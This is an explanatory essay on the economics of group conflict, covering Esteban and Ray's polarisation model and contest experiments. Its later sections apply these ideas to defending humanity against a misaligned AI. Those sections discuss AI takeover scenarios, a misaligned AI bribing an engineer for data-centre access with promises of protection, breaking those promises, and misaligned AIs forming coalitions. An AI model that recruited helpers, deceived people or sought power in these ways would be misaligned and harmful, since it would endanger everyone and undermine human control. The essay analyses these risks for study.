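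An older line of research asks which countries have more conflict, instead of which groups fight. In their 2011 model, Esteban and Ray start from a society already in conflict and ask how much its groups spend on it. For a large population, they find that

intensity ≈ κ[λP + (1 − λ)F].

Intensity is the value of the resources people spend on conflict relative to what is at stake. As before, κ is cohesion and λ is the publicness of the prize. P and F are two ways to describe how a population divides into groups. If nᵢ is group i's share of the population, fractionalisation is

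F = Σ nᵢ(1 − nᵢ),

which is the probability that two people chosen at random belong to different groups. If all groups are equally far apart in what they want, polarisation is

P = Σ nᵢ²(1 − nᵢ).

The extra nᵢ reflects what victory is worth to a group as a whole. An oil field has the same total value whichever group wins it, but a state religion is worth more in total to a larger group because more people enjoy it. A cohesive group considers this total, so a public prize makes large groups spend more.

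With two equal groups, F is 0.5 and P is 0.25. With ten equal groups, F rises to 0.9 and P falls to 0.09. By this formula, a country with ten groups should have more intense conflict over oil than a country with two, but less intense conflict over religion or political power. Esteban, Mayoral and Ray explain in their 2012 review article *Ethnicity and Conflict* that polarisation is greatest when a population is divided into two equal camps, and falls as those camps split into smaller groups.

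The full polarisation measure also includes the distance between each pair of groups, defined as how much members of one would lose if the other imposed its preferred policies. Distance matters only for the public part of the prize. A group that loses the oil is equally worse off whichever rival takes it, but it may object much more to one rival's state religion than to another's.

Esteban, Mayoral and Ray (2011), in *Ethnicity and Conflict*, tested the formula on 138 countries between 1960 and 2008. They used differences between languages as a proxy for distances between groups. Spanish and Catalan are close because they share several branches of the language tree, whereas Spanish and Basque belong to unrelated families.

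Esteban and colleagues find that conflict is more likely in countries with higher polarisation or higher fractionalisation. If a country moves from the 20th to the 80th percentile of polarisation and is otherwise average, its probability of conflict in a five-year period rises from about 13% to 29%. The same move in fractionalisation raises it from 12% to 25%. The result for polarisation is more robust, because it remains significant when they define groups purely by language, while the result for fractionalisation doesn't.

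To test the role of the prize, the study estimates how public it is in each country by comparing oil reserves per head with an index of autocracy and missing rights multiplied by income per head. Polarisation has a stronger effect on conflict where the prize is more public, and fractionalisation has a stronger effect where it is more private. Once the study allows for these differences, neither polarisation nor fractionalisation has a significant effect of its own, as the theory implies.

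This supports the idea that the kind of prize affects conflict, but it doesn't independently confirm the results for individual groups. Both studies draw on the same database of armed conflicts, use oil and political repression to represent the two prizes, and share two authors.

The country results are even weaker evidence on whether members of large groups work less hard. Esteban and Ray derive their formula by setting every group's chance of winning equal to its share of the population, as if people in all groups made the same effort. They acknowledge that this leaves out Olson and Pareto's claim that small groups try harder. In their simulations, the formula's correlation with the exact level of conflict is still above 0.96 in every case they report except one with a purely public prize, where it is 0.88. So a country's overall level of conflict can fit the formula well whether or not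 its small groups try harder.

### Leaders or free riders?

In a 2016 draft, Mayoral and Ray acknowledge that they neglect the free-rider problem by giving each side a leader. In the published paper, they argue that free riding could explain why small groups fight over oil, but that it implies nothing about group size when the prize is public.

That is true of Olson's informal argument, but not of Esteban and Ray's 2001 model. Suppose every member on both sides decides for herself how much effort to make, and the marginal cost of effort rises from zero. In groups of thousands or more, each person gives up almost nothing compared with what she can expect to gain. A group then does better by fighting whenever its chance of winning exceeds the share it would get in peace. With the same peacetime rules, any group with less than half the population would fight over oil, and any group with more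 than half would fight over a public prize. Free riding therefore produces the same general pattern as obedience to a leader, but with different thresholds.

Data on who won could help distinguish the two accounts. When α is between 0 and 1, the larger side is more likely to win the oil if leaders set effort, but less likely if members each choose their own. But Mayoral and Ray's data don't include who won, so a group that fights for twenty years and loses counts as far more conflict-prone than one that wins within a year.

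Esteban and colleagues offer some evidence on free riding. The full version of the formula has another term, which depends on the average distance between groups and is positive if κ is below 1 and negative if it is above 1. They estimate a negative effect, which would mean that people value each fellow member's gain at least as much as their own. But the estimate is imprecise, with a p-value of 0.068 in their main results and 0.121 when they define groups by language.

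Esteban and colleagues note that if cohesion is high in the conflicts they observe, this may reflect selection, since a group has to overcome free riding before it can fight a war. Mayoral and Ray's data include groups that never fought, but don't record whether the members of those groups were content with peace or were each waiting for someone else to act.

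## Evidence from laboratory contests: do members of large groups hold back?

Records of civil wars show which groups fought, but not how much each member contributed. In a laboratory, economists can set the size of the groups, pay people according to the result and record every contribution. In most experiments that vary group size, the larger group wins more often than the models predict. Its members often hold back, but less than self-interest would imply.

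In a typical experiment, each participant receives points that are worth money, decides how many to spend on the contest and keeps the rest. A group's chance of winning equals its share of all the points spent, and costs are linear.

### Four people against one

Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2010), in *Intergroup Conflict and Intra-Group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game*, compared contests between two individuals, between two groups of four, and between a group of four and an individual. Each member of a winning group received the full prize, so the prize was public. A group of any size should then spend a quarter of what victory is worth to one member. For a prize of 1,000, that is 250, whether it comes from one person or from four together. (Sheremeta describes the prize as divided among the winners, but he also gives the prediction as a quarter of the prize. If four people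 had split it, the prediction would be a sixteenth.)

Groups spent much more than individuals, so an individual facing a group of four was unlikely to win, although the model predicts an even chance. Both groups and individuals spent more than predicted, and towards the end of the experiment the groups' losses were still 257% of the predicted level.

The members of these groups were still free riding to some extent. If each group had acted as one, counting what all four members stood to gain, it would have spent four times the amount predicted for free riders. On average, the groups spent about halfway between the two amounts, though some members contributed much more than others.

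### When members can punish one another

In another version of the experiment, members saw what each of the others had contributed and could then punish them. Punishing someone costs the punisher and brings no direct gain, so a self-interested member would never do it, and the prediction stays the same. But people did punish, members' contributions became more alike, and losses rose to 869% of the predicted level.

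That is more than twice what a group acting as a single player would spend. With a prize of 1,000 points, members spend about 543 each on average for a 50% chance of winning, which is worth 500. The average member would have been better off if neither group had spent anything, and slightly better off even by giving up the prize.

Punishment may still help a group whose rivals don't have it. Sheremeta cites an experiment by Sääksvuori and colleagues in which groups that could punish did better than groups that couldn't. Talking has a similar effect. In experiments by Cason and colleagues, groups whose members could talk coordinated better, which made the contests costlier. Groups kept choosing to talk even though it lowered their earnings.

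Leaders can also coordinate a group without power to compel its members. Eisenkopf found that members generally adjusted their effort to what their leader recommended, especially when the leader's pay didn't depend on the result. Esteban and Ray's model of cohesion leaves open who will do the work of holding a group together. These findings partly answer that question, since they show that some people will do it at their own expense, at least in small groups.

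### Larger groups against smaller ones

In the earliest experiment with unequal groups that Sheremeta reports, from 1989, Rapoport and Bornstein set three people against five, and each person could contribute either everything or nothing. Members of the larger group contributed less, as Olson would expect, but the larger group still won more often. Levine and Palfrey found the same pattern in voting experiments.

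In *Public Good Provision in Inter-team Conflicts*, Kugler, Rapoport and Pazy (2009) let 96 students choose how much to contribute. Teams of three and five competed for a prize of 150 in each of 80 rounds, and each student received 40 points per round. Teammates changed every round, so nobody could build a reputation. The winning team divided the prize equally in half of the sessions and in proportion to contributions in the other half.

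With equal division, members of the small team should contribute 7.8 points each and members of the large team 2.8, which gives the small team a 62.5% chance of winning. With proportional division, everyone should contribute 32.8 points, which gives the large team a 62.5% chance. In the experiment, the large team was more likely to win under both rules. Kugler and colleagues even found that people contributed more when they were in the larger team.

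However, the design favoured the larger team for a reason unrelated to the prize. Each point someone contributed also paid half a point to every member of her own team, whether or not the team won. A contribution of one point therefore earned her teammates two points between them in the team of five but only one in the team of three. Someone who cared a quarter as much about each teammate's earnings as about her own would have no reason to hold back in the larger team, even without a prize. The larger team also had more points in total, as Kugler and colleagues acknowledge.

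March and Sahm (2023), in *The perks of being in the smaller team*, report an experiment without this complication. A team of two and a team of four competed for 600 points, which the winners split equally. Each person's contributions also counted towards a separate prize of 600 points, which one of the six would win alone. The individual prize gives members of the large team an extra reason to contribute, so the two teams should spend equal amounts in total. The table shows members' average effort over all 20 rounds and their average earnings from the two randomly drawn rounds that counted for payment.

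| | Team of two | Team of four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted effort per member | 150 | 75 |
| Actual effort per member | 192 | 136 |
| Predicted team effort | 300 | 300 |
| Actual team effort | 384 | 543 |
| Average earnings per member | €9.56 | €8.34 |

Members of both teams spent more than the model predicts, by 28% in the small team and 81% in the large one. Members of the large team did hold back compared with members of the small team, but by less than the half that the model predicts. The large team won the team prize 60% of the time, yet its members earned less than the small team's members. Esteban and Ray's model also allows this combination.

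Sheremeta concluded in 2015 that larger groups were more likely to win in every existing experiment. *Communication in Asymmetric Group Competition over Public Goods* (Zhang, 2016) later reported an exception. When members could not talk, the larger group won only half the time because of poor coordination. Coordination improved when members could talk before deciding what to contribute.

### Why people contribute more than predicted

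People also overspend when they compete alone. Sheremeta examined 30 experiments with individuals and found a median excess of 72%. One reason is that people enjoy winning, apart from the money. Winners don't have to divide this enjoyment among themselves, so it can reduce a large group's disadvantage when they split cash. But if costs are linear and everyone enjoys winning equally, it can't give the large group an advantage, because a member of the larger group never stands to gain more than a member of the smaller one.

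Overspending also seems to be greatest when members could gain by free riding. Kugler and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with teams of four in which contributions matched the prediction closely when the winners divided the prize by effort, but were well above it when they divided it equally. Similarly, March and Sahm found that average efforts were within 10% of the prediction when they replaced the team prize with a second individual contest inside each team.

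Concern for teammates could explain this pattern. If people care about what their teammates gain, they have more reason to contribute when victory benefits more people. *The Effect of Conflict History on Cooperation Within and Between Groups* (2014) suggests that conflict can create this concern. After a contest between groups, people cooperated more within their own group and less with the other one.

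Loyalty to one's own group can come with hostility towards its rivals, a combination that biologists call parochial altruism. Sheremeta considers the evidence for it mixed, because experiments find generosity towards one's own group more often than hostility towards others. *In‐Group Versus Out‐Group Preferences in Intergroup Conflict* (2025) points out that earlier experiments on group identity were not designed to separate the effects of loyalty from those of hostility.

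Parochial altruism can't explain why the larger team did so well in March and Sahm's experiment, because they chose the prizes to rule it out. A member who spends more improves her teammates' chance of sharing the team prize but worsens their chance of winning the individual prize. At the predicted efforts, these effects cancel exactly, so caring about her teammates gives her no reason to spend more. Hostility to the rival team gives members of both teams the same extra reason to spend, because another point of effort from either team reduces the other team's expected winnings by the same amount.

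Simple mistakes may explain some of the larger team's success. If people mostly ignore their incentives, members of both teams will spend similar amounts, and the larger team will win more often because it has more members. With equal effort per person, the team of four would have won two-thirds of the time. Its members' actual efforts gave it a 58% chance of winning, compared with a predicted 50%. In the last ten rounds, when people had more experience, its chance was about 56%. The advantage might have shrunk further with more practice, but 20 rounds are too few to tell.

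### Do groups start more fights?

In all of these experiments, people had to take part in the contest. Ke, Morath and Seelos (2023), in *Do groups fight more?*, instead let 368 students in Wuhan choose between fighting and a safe payment. The contestants were individuals or pairs. A pair had to agree on a joint effort, and its members split both the cost and the prize equally, so neither could free ride.

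The prizes gave every participant an expected 50 points from fighting and 52 from peace, whatever the size of either side, so anyone who wanted only money should always have chosen peace. If the two sides disagreed, a coin toss decided whether they fought. The table shows how often people chose to fight over 24 rounds.

| Situation | Chose to fight |
| --- | --- |
| Individual facing an individual | 55% |
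| Member of a pair facing a pair | 56% |
| Member of a pair facing a pair, when partners could stay together | 63% |
| Member of a pair facing an individual | 71% |
| Individual facing a pair | 42% |

Being in a group made little difference by itself. In the later rounds, members of randomly formed pairs were, if anything, less willing to fight than individuals (p = 0.053). This reluctance was mainly among members of pairs that had previously taken a long time to agree on how much effort to make. Partners who had chosen to stay together were more willing to fight than members of new pairs. Group members who said it bothered them when others didn't accept them were also more willing to fight, but this trait had no clear effect among people fighting alone.

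Outnumbering the opponent had a larger effect, even though pairs won only 50.4% of their fights against individuals. Many pair members expected to win more than half of these fights, while individuals facing a pair were more likely to expect to win less than half. People who thought they had a better chance of winning were more willing to fight, but these beliefs explained only part of the difference between pairs and individuals. Ke and colleagues suggest that people may also enjoy fighting more when they outnumber their opponent.

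Most participants would have earned more by choosing peace. Across the treatments, they spent an average of 75 to 83 points per fight instead of the predicted 50, and earned 20 to 34 points instead of the 52 offered for peace. Individuals and members of pairs overspent by similar amounts. In other experiments, groups spend much more than individuals, and this result suggests that they do so because members free ride less than predicted, rather than because being in a group makes each person more aggressive.

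Mayoral and Ray's model of civil conflict assumes that both sides judge their chances correctly. If real groups misjudge their strength as these pairs did, large groups will start some fights they would avoid in the model, whatever the prize.

### Rising costs remain untested

No experiment appears to have tested Esteban and Ray's condition directly. A test would have to vary both group size and how fast the cost of each additional unit of effort rises. Sheremeta lists rising unit costs as a question for future research, and experiments that vary group size have mostly used linear costs.

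Ma and Trevisan (2023) come closest in *An Experiment on Inequality within Groups in Contest*, because each further unit of effort costs more than the one before. But they study inequality within a group, so every contest is between two pairs. They find that a pair does moderately better if it divides the prize unequally, and much better if the larger share goes to the more able member. They also find that people overspend, so overspending isn't limited to contests with linear costs.

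Ma and Trevisan's design could be adapted to test Esteban and Ray's predictions. It uses a prize that the winners divide and costs that rise relatively slowly, which means that α is below 1 if the cost elasticity is constant. Esteban and Ray predict that a larger group will lose more often than a smaller one under these conditions. If α were raised above 1, the larger group should win more often.

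The predicted change is small for groups of the usual size. If five people compete with three for a prize that the winners split equally, Esteban and Ray's formula gives the five a 37.5% chance of winning with linear costs, 50% with quadratic costs and 54% when α is 2. Four people against one would be a clearer test, with corresponding figures of 20%, 50% and 61%. Larger groups usually win in the laboratory even when costs are linear, so an experiment must show that their advantage increases with α, not just that they win when costs rise quickly.

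Some experiments use physical work, which gets harder as people tire. Sheremeta describes a field experiment in which people picking oranges produced 35% more when their team competed with another for a bonus. Output also tended to rise over time with the contest and fall without it. This is evidence that free riding is limited even when effort is tiring, but the experiment did not test whether larger teams did better.

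### From small groups to very large ones

Apart from Levine and Palfrey's elections, which had up to 51 voters, the experiments described here that compare larger and smaller groups had at most five people in a group. Olson was thinking of much larger groups, in which nobody's contribution is noticeable, so these experiments can't rule out his claim about them.

How the results extend to larger groups depends on why people contribute more than predicted. In the contest between ten people and a thousand over 1,000 in cash, with linear costs, the thousand win 1% of the time if everyone is self-interested. If everyone in both groups instead contributes at least 0.1 units out of loyalty, a tenth of what each of the thousand would receive from a victory, the thousand contribute 100 units in total. The large group then wins 99% of the time, because no member of the small group gains by contributing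 more than 0.1.

So even a little loyalty can reverse the prediction, provided it doesn't fade as the group grows. The experiments don't establish whether it fades. Participants often knew they had only a few teammates, and in some experiments they could talk to or punish them. In a group of thousands, members may feel less loyalty to one another and find it harder to notice who is holding back.

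The sums at stake were also small. March and Sahm's participants earned about €15 for 90 minutes, and Ke and colleagues' earned about $10 for an hour. Giving up a few points to support a team is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a job or risking one's life. People may also pay closer attention to their incentives when more is at stake, which would reduce the mistakes that seem to help large groups in the laboratory.

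## The case that survival against misaligned AI is a purely public prize

Suppose a misaligned AI will kill everyone unless somebody stops it. If somebody does, the survival of a nurse in Lima takes nothing away from the survival of a farmer in Kenya. Nobody could have saved the nurse and excluded the farmer, because the AI would have killed both or neither. On this view, survival is a purely public prize.

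If survival is the only thing at stake, the winners have nothing to split. Each person receives the full value of staying alive, whether the human side has a thousand members or eight billion. In Esteban and Ray's terms, the prize's publicness λ is 1.

Living people use food, land and energy, so each survivor does leave less for the others. But a coalition against AI can grow by recruiting people who are already alive and who would survive its victory whether or not they joined. New members therefore add to its effort without adding claims on those resources. By contrast, someone who joins a group fighting over oil gains a claim on the revenue.

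### Why nobody would be left out

The argument depends on the premise that a misaligned AI would kill everyone or no one. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) state it most bluntly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that if any company or group builds an artificial superintelligence (an AI smarter than any person) with anything like current techniques and understanding, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", which would include the people who built it.

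Yudkowsky and Soares make a claim about what such an AI would do, not about public goods. The claim is conditional on current techniques and understanding, and they add that nobody has built a superintelligence yet and that people can still prevent it. They also don't claim certainty. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an online supplement to the book, they compare the book's title to a warning shouted at a friend about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might save the friend, but nobody should count on it. They likewise think it unlikely that an AI would keep people alive.

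Some people might survive an AI that attacked only those who stood in its way, but nobody would survive one that used up the environment. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI would have a use for the energy stored in living things. It estimates roughly that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, though the writer says they have not checked this figure for years. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes an industrial expansion that might boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for materials. A country could not protect its citizens from that by staying neutral.

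The Redwood post also describes killings that might not include everyone, such as those that help an AI seize or keep power. The premise that everyone shares one fate is therefore weaker for an AI that kills selectively than for one that destroys the environment people live in.

### From preventing disasters to AI safety

The idea that preventing human extinction is a public good did not begin with AI. A report by the Future of Humanity Institute (2017), then a research centre at Oxford, called reducing existential risks a global public good. Existential risks are those that could permanently curtail humanity's opportunity to flourish, and the report's examples included nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

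Economists expect too little spending on public goods, because whoever pays receives only part of the benefit. If a country with 5% of the world's people lowered the risk of human extinction, it would receive about 5% of the benefit to people now alive. Its share is far smaller if future generations count too, and even a world government could not charge people who don't yet exist.

*How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* points out that many people reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. The case for λ = 1 doesn't need that premise, because people alive today already share survival without dividing it. Counting future people makes the shortfall in spending larger but doesn't make the prize more public.

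AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, applied the idea to "friendly AI", which it defines as safe superintelligence deployed for the benefit of humanity. It used a classification by the economist Scott Barrett, who sorts global public goods by whose efforts determine the supply. Solving the technical problems of safety is a "single best effort" good, like deflecting an asteroid. One capable country may do it out of self-interest and protect everyone else in the process. Preventing any country from keeping the benefits of superintelligence for itself is a "mutual restraint" good, like the non-use of nuclear weapons. AI Impacts expects this to be harder, because each government would be tempted to break ranks. (The analysis assumes that governments, rather than companies, lead the development of superintelligence.)

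In September 2024, a group of leading AI scientists from China and the West met in Venice. They wrote in a joint statement that the global nature of the risks "makes it necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good", as Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reports.

### The Oxford paper and its reservations

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) give the fullest treatment in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They compare AI safety with a stable climate, world peace and pandemic prevention, and in each case separate the good from the tools for providing it. For example, a stable climate is a good, and agreements to reduce emissions are a tool.

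The tools used to produce a public good can themselves be private. An engineer who spends a year testing one company's systems cannot spend the same year on a rival's. A government might keep a safety technique secret to preserve a technological lead. But if the technique lowered the risk of human extinction, the government could not limit that benefit to its own citizens.

On the strongest version of the premise, misaligned AI would kill everyone, which makes survival a purer public good than any of the three comparisons. Climate change harms some countries much more than others, a country can sometimes stay out of a war, and a vaccine can protect one person without protecting her neighbour.

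Blomquist and colleagues claim less than this. Their definition of AI safety covers problems ranging from bias and privacy violations to catastrophic failures, and many of these problems harm some people and not others. They describe seven ways to apply the idea of a public good to AI, including shared scientific knowledge and human agency (people's ability to make meaningful choices), but don't settle on one. They conclude only that AI safety might be framed as a global public good, and they note that not all 16 co-authors agree with every point.

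They also have several reservations:

- If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and governments that build the most advanced systems may feel less responsible for it.
- Some safety research also makes AI more capable. Understanding better how a model works can help people to oversee it, but it can also help them to build a more powerful one, so sharing the research may add to the danger.
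- Developing countries may see safety requirements as a barrier to their own progress, as many saw limits on emissions.
- Companies may do less safety research if others expect them to give the results away.

These are serious problems for anyone organising the work. But they concern who should pay for it and which tools are wise to share, so they don't show that survival is less than a purely public prize.

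*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) argues more briefly for treating the safety of AI systems as a public good, because nobody has to pay to benefit from a system's safe operation and any number of people can benefit. This is right about bystanders but less clearly right about customers, who get the benefit of a more reliable product only if they buy it. "AI safety" therefore covers some goods that sellers can restrict to buyers, even if survival is not one of them.

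### Where survival fits among collective action problems

*Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) summarises a review that de Neufville wrote with Seth Baum. The review classifies collective action problems by whether individual interests match those of the group, whether the goods are excludable or rivalrous, and whether success depends on one actor or many. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where de Neufville worked, gives common technical platforms as an example of interests that match and adversarial competition over AI as an example of interests that diverge.

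Survival is not clearly a public or a private prize. Almost everyone wants the same outcome, but their interests conflict over who should bear the burden of achieving it.

According to de Neufville, individual and group interests are typically easy to align when a good is excludable but not rivalrous, because suppliers can limit it to people who have paid, as a cinema does. Survival against misaligned AI is not rivalrous either, but nobody can be excluded from it, so the simplest way to fund it, charging for access, is unavailable.

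How many people must act depends on the method. One laboratory might discover how to make superintelligence safe, and everyone could then use the discovery, but a ban on superintelligence works only if every potential builder complies.

### Staying alive, keeping control and sharing the future

People who describe a good outcome with AI often mean more than survival. They may also mean that humans, or their own country, keep political control, and that they or their descendants get a share of the resources available to a future civilisation. These three prizes differ in how excludable and how rival they are.

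| Prize | Does one person's gain leave less for others? | Can the winners leave people out? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staying alive | No | No, if the AI would kill everyone or no one |
| Political control | Rights: no. Power to decide: yes | Yes |
| Resources of the long-run future | Yes | Yes |

Political control is partly an undivided prize because it includes rights, though a government can restrict those rights to a favoured group. The power to decide what an AI system does is rivalrous, because two governments that want different things can't both make the final decision. Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes the goal of competition between the United States and China as "a national strategic advantage that its rivals could not match", which only one side can hold.

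If an AI permanently disempowered humanity, everyone would lose their say. Blomquist and colleagues suggest, when they discuss human agency, that human control as a whole is therefore a universal good. But preventing this loss wouldn't give everyone a say. If a dictator commanded the most powerful AI, humans would still be in control, but nearly all of them would be powerless, and the gain from human control might go to a few.

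The resources of the long-run future are the clearest private prize of the three. A reader's comment on *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes winning the race as "using the whole resources of the lightcone for your values". The lightcone is the part of the universe that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach. If one group uses a star's energy, another can't, and whoever reaches the star first may be able to keep others away.

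Dividing a prize this large might matter only to some people. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, or about 12 for each person alive. Someone who had no use for more than one star would hardly notice if her share fell from 12 to 6, but someone who wanted to create as many happy lives as possible would lose half of what she cared about.

Humanity could also keep one of these prizes and lose the others. Redwood Research estimates that an expanding AI would probably give up less than a billionth of the resources available to it by preserving Earth. Keeping people alive only as uploads, which are computer simulations of their minds, might take a trillionth. An AI with even a slight preference for human survival could therefore let people live and take almost everything else. Redwood Research adds that a slight preference wouldn't be enough if the AI were in a hurry, for example if it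 would lose more than a millionth of what it stood to gain by waiting a month.

A human victory could have a similar result if a country that controlled a safe superintelligence left everyone alive but kept the power and resources for itself. AI Impacts includes protection against this in its definition of friendly AI, so friendly AI is a broader prize than survival and harder to call purely public. Of the three prizes, only staying alive is clearly undivided.

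### A benefit for people who never joined

Survival is a universal public good because, unlike the airport in Baik and Lee's contest, it would also go to people outside the winning coalition, including those who contributed nothing to the effort or opposed it. If fifty countries together lowered the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%, everyone in the other countries would get the same reduction.

In Esteban and Ray's model, a group is everyone who most prefers the same outcome. By that definition, nearly all of humanity is already on the human side, and someone who stays out of the coalition is a member who contributes nothing. Her incentives are the same whether she is described as an outsider or as a member who contributes nothing, because she survives if the others succeed.

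As with clean air in the earlier example, human groups may not need to compete with each other for survival. If two countries each try to build a safe superintelligence first, and either one's success would save everyone, they compete only for control and resources. In a contest against the AI itself, however, survival is the only thing at stake.

Each member's reward from a public prize doesn't shrink as the coalition grows, but members receive it whether or not they contribute. Blomquist and colleagues warn that companies and countries may free ride on one another's spending on safety. In *AI exemplifies the ‘free rider’ problem*, Juvshik argues that this problem is a reason for governments to regulate AI.

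Promises to contribute may not last either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that cooperation on safety has to continue for years or decades, while political systems work on much shorter timescales. In the United States, a 2023 order required companies building powerful AI models to share safety details with the government, and the next administration ended it. A country that had agreed to contribute because others were contributing would have to worry about every change of government among them.

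### Is wanting to live reason enough to help?

Even someone who doesn't care about humanity has her own life at stake in this contest, and those who stress the danger see that as grounds for hope. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that leaders who expected superintelligence to kill them and their children would sincerely keep a treaty against building it and help enforce it.

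Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume in *The Manhattan Trap* that states are rational and put survival first. They argue that a race to build superintelligence would raise the risk of war between great powers and of humans losing control of the technology. States with these priorities would therefore have reason not to race.

One person's effort barely changes the odds of survival, however much she wants to live. Suppose someone would pay $10 for each one-in-a-million reduction in her risk of death. If a $1,000 donation lowered the risk of extinction by one in forty million, that reduction would be worth 25 cents to her. It would be worth the same to each of billions of other people, so humanity would gain far more than $1,000 from the donation, but a selfish person would not make it.

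The reply is much weaker against people whose decisions do change the odds. If the same person were a head of government and could lower the risk by one percentage point, that would be worth $100,000 to her at the same rate. This is what Olson calls a privileged group, in which some member gains enough to act alone. Blomquist and colleagues think that great powers may fill this role in AI safety, though they warn that acting without coordination could also intensify a race. So the selfish motive is a better reason to expect action from a few leaders than from a mass movement.

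The argument also works better for restraint than for contributions. If a developer believes that its own superintelligence would kill everyone, including its staff, it has no reason to build one, whatever anyone else does. It can't free ride on the restraint of others, because building one itself would be fatal. But inspections, enforcement and safety research cost money, and each country would rather somebody else paid.

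The danger then comes from developers who don't believe the warning. If 20 organisations could build a superintelligence and each independently had a 98% chance of holding back, the chance that all 20 would hold back is about 67%.

Wanting to live can even be a reason to build superintelligence. The commenter on *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* first thought that even a modest chance of killing everyone was worth avoiding, but then noticed that for an individual decision-maker, getting superintelligence soon could mean living almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. An elderly leader who expected this might accept a risk that her grandchildren would refuse. The owners of a treatment for ageing could also sell it to some people and withhold it from others, which they could not do with protection from extinction.

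## The case that survival is partly private, or that other prizes outweigh it

Survival is a universal public good if a misaligned AI would kill everyone or no one. But an AI that needed human help might offer to spare the people who helped it. Even if everyone would live or die together, people could still compete for things they can't all have. Whoever led a successful defence might gain lasting power over everyone else, and a company that takes risks with AI keeps the profit while everyone bears the danger.

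### If an AI could spare its helpers

Suppose humans have a 70% chance of defeating a misaligned AI that would otherwise kill everyone. The AI offers to protect an engineer if she gives it access to a data centre, and she thinks there is a 5% chance it would keep its word. If she refuses, her chance of living is 70%. If she accepts, and her help barely changes the odds, her chance rises to about 71.5%, because she might also survive an AI victory.

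So she has a selfish reason to change sides even though she almost completely distrusts the AI. But if her help lowered humanity's chance of survival by only a hundredth of a percentage point, 800,000 more people would die on average.

An offer like this makes survival excludable, but not necessarily a private prize. If the AI could protect any number of helpers, adding another wouldn't reduce the protection available to the others. If it had a shelter with a thousand places, those places would be a private prize, and each new recruit would reduce the others' chance of getting one. The unlimited offer is more dangerous to the human side because it stays just as attractive however many people accept it.

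Humans can make threats of their own, since they could punish anyone who helped the AI if they win. In the example, the engineer would be deterred if she were sure that a human victory would lead to a punishment that took away just over 2% of what her life is worth to her. But the threat weakens as the AI gets stronger. If humans had only a 10% chance of winning, the punishment would have to take away 45%.

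### When would an AI keep its promise?

An AI can pay the engineer in advance, and she can check that the money has arrived. It can protect her from the consequences of its victory only after it has won, when it may no longer need her.

A misaligned AI might spare the people who helped it because it still needed them to run power stations and repair data centres, but only until it could replace them. It might also keep its promises to them so that other people would trust its offers, but only while it was still recruiting. It would have a more lasting reason if it preferred to keep promises, or if it had rewritten its own code so that it had to keep them and could prove this. Its helpers would then have to understand the proof, or trust somebody who did.

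If sparing people would take almost none of an AI's resources, as Redwood Research estimates, then its promise to spare an engineer who helps it is easier to believe. But the engineer also has less reason to accept, because the AI might spare the people who refused as well. The engineer gains from changing sides only to the extent that the AI would treat helpers better than everyone else.

However, a promise that wouldn't convince a careful person could still attract some recruits, and some people might help without realising they were changing sides. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has written that he is particularly concerned about people giving resources to a misaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

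Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have studied bargains between an AI and humanity as a whole. In their model, each side can attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other side does, each does better by attacking, so both attack. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts, so that both sides have more to gain from peace.

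Their model treats humanity as a single player, which rules out separate deals between an AI and some humans. Enforceable contracts might make such deals easier. If courts held an AI to its promises, individuals would have more reason to believe its offers, unless the courts refused to enforce contracts that endangered other people.

### Who holds power after a victory

In 2019, Christiano described the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that whatever a misaligned AI does to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources can do something equivalent. Suppose the AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. If the humans divide into 99 equal groups and each does as well as the AI, humans should end up with 99% of the influence.

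Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important is that humans may be unable to build AI systems that share their goals, in which case they couldn't copy a strategy that relies on such systems. Others come from human disunity. For example, misaligned AI systems with simple goals might form a coalition more easily than 99 groups of humans would. A small group could also threaten to destroy the world unless it received half of everything, and the majority couldn't copy that threat.

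If the assumption is roughly right, influence over the future is a private prize. The shares add up to 100%, and a group that gains a larger share early on may keep it. This also applies among humans. A country that led the defence against AI and ended up with 60% of the world's computing power could expect to keep about 60% of the influence, so its allies have reason to worry about who leads.

A made-up example shows how this could weaken the defence. Two countries each value survival at 100 and control of the world after a victory at 30. If one lets the other lead a joint defence, they have a 90% chance of surviving, but only the leader gets control. If they defend themselves separately, they have an 80% chance of surviving, and each is equally likely to end up in control. Following is worth 90 to a country, while separate defence is worth 0.8 × (100 + 15) = 92, where 15 is the value of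 an even chance at control. Each country therefore refuses to follow, even though separate defence doubles the risk of extinction and both countries value survival more than three times as much as control.

If the two countries could agree to share control equally, a joint defence would be worth 0.9 × (100 + 15) = 103.5 to each. But the leader would have to keep the agreement after the victory, when it no longer needed its ally. Nitzan and Ueda's groups face the same difficulty when they promise to reward members for their efforts.

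### How much the spoils matter

One reply is that the future could be so rich that nobody would risk extinction for a larger share. Growth strengthens this reply, because if the world economy grew by 30% a year, a country half as rich as another would be less than three years behind it. In the two-country example, each country would follow the other if it valued control at less than 25.

The argument from abundance works for wealth but not for power. A country with twice as many weapons as its neighbour can threaten that neighbour however rich both are. Abundance also makes little difference to people who want as much of the universe as possible to reflect their own values.

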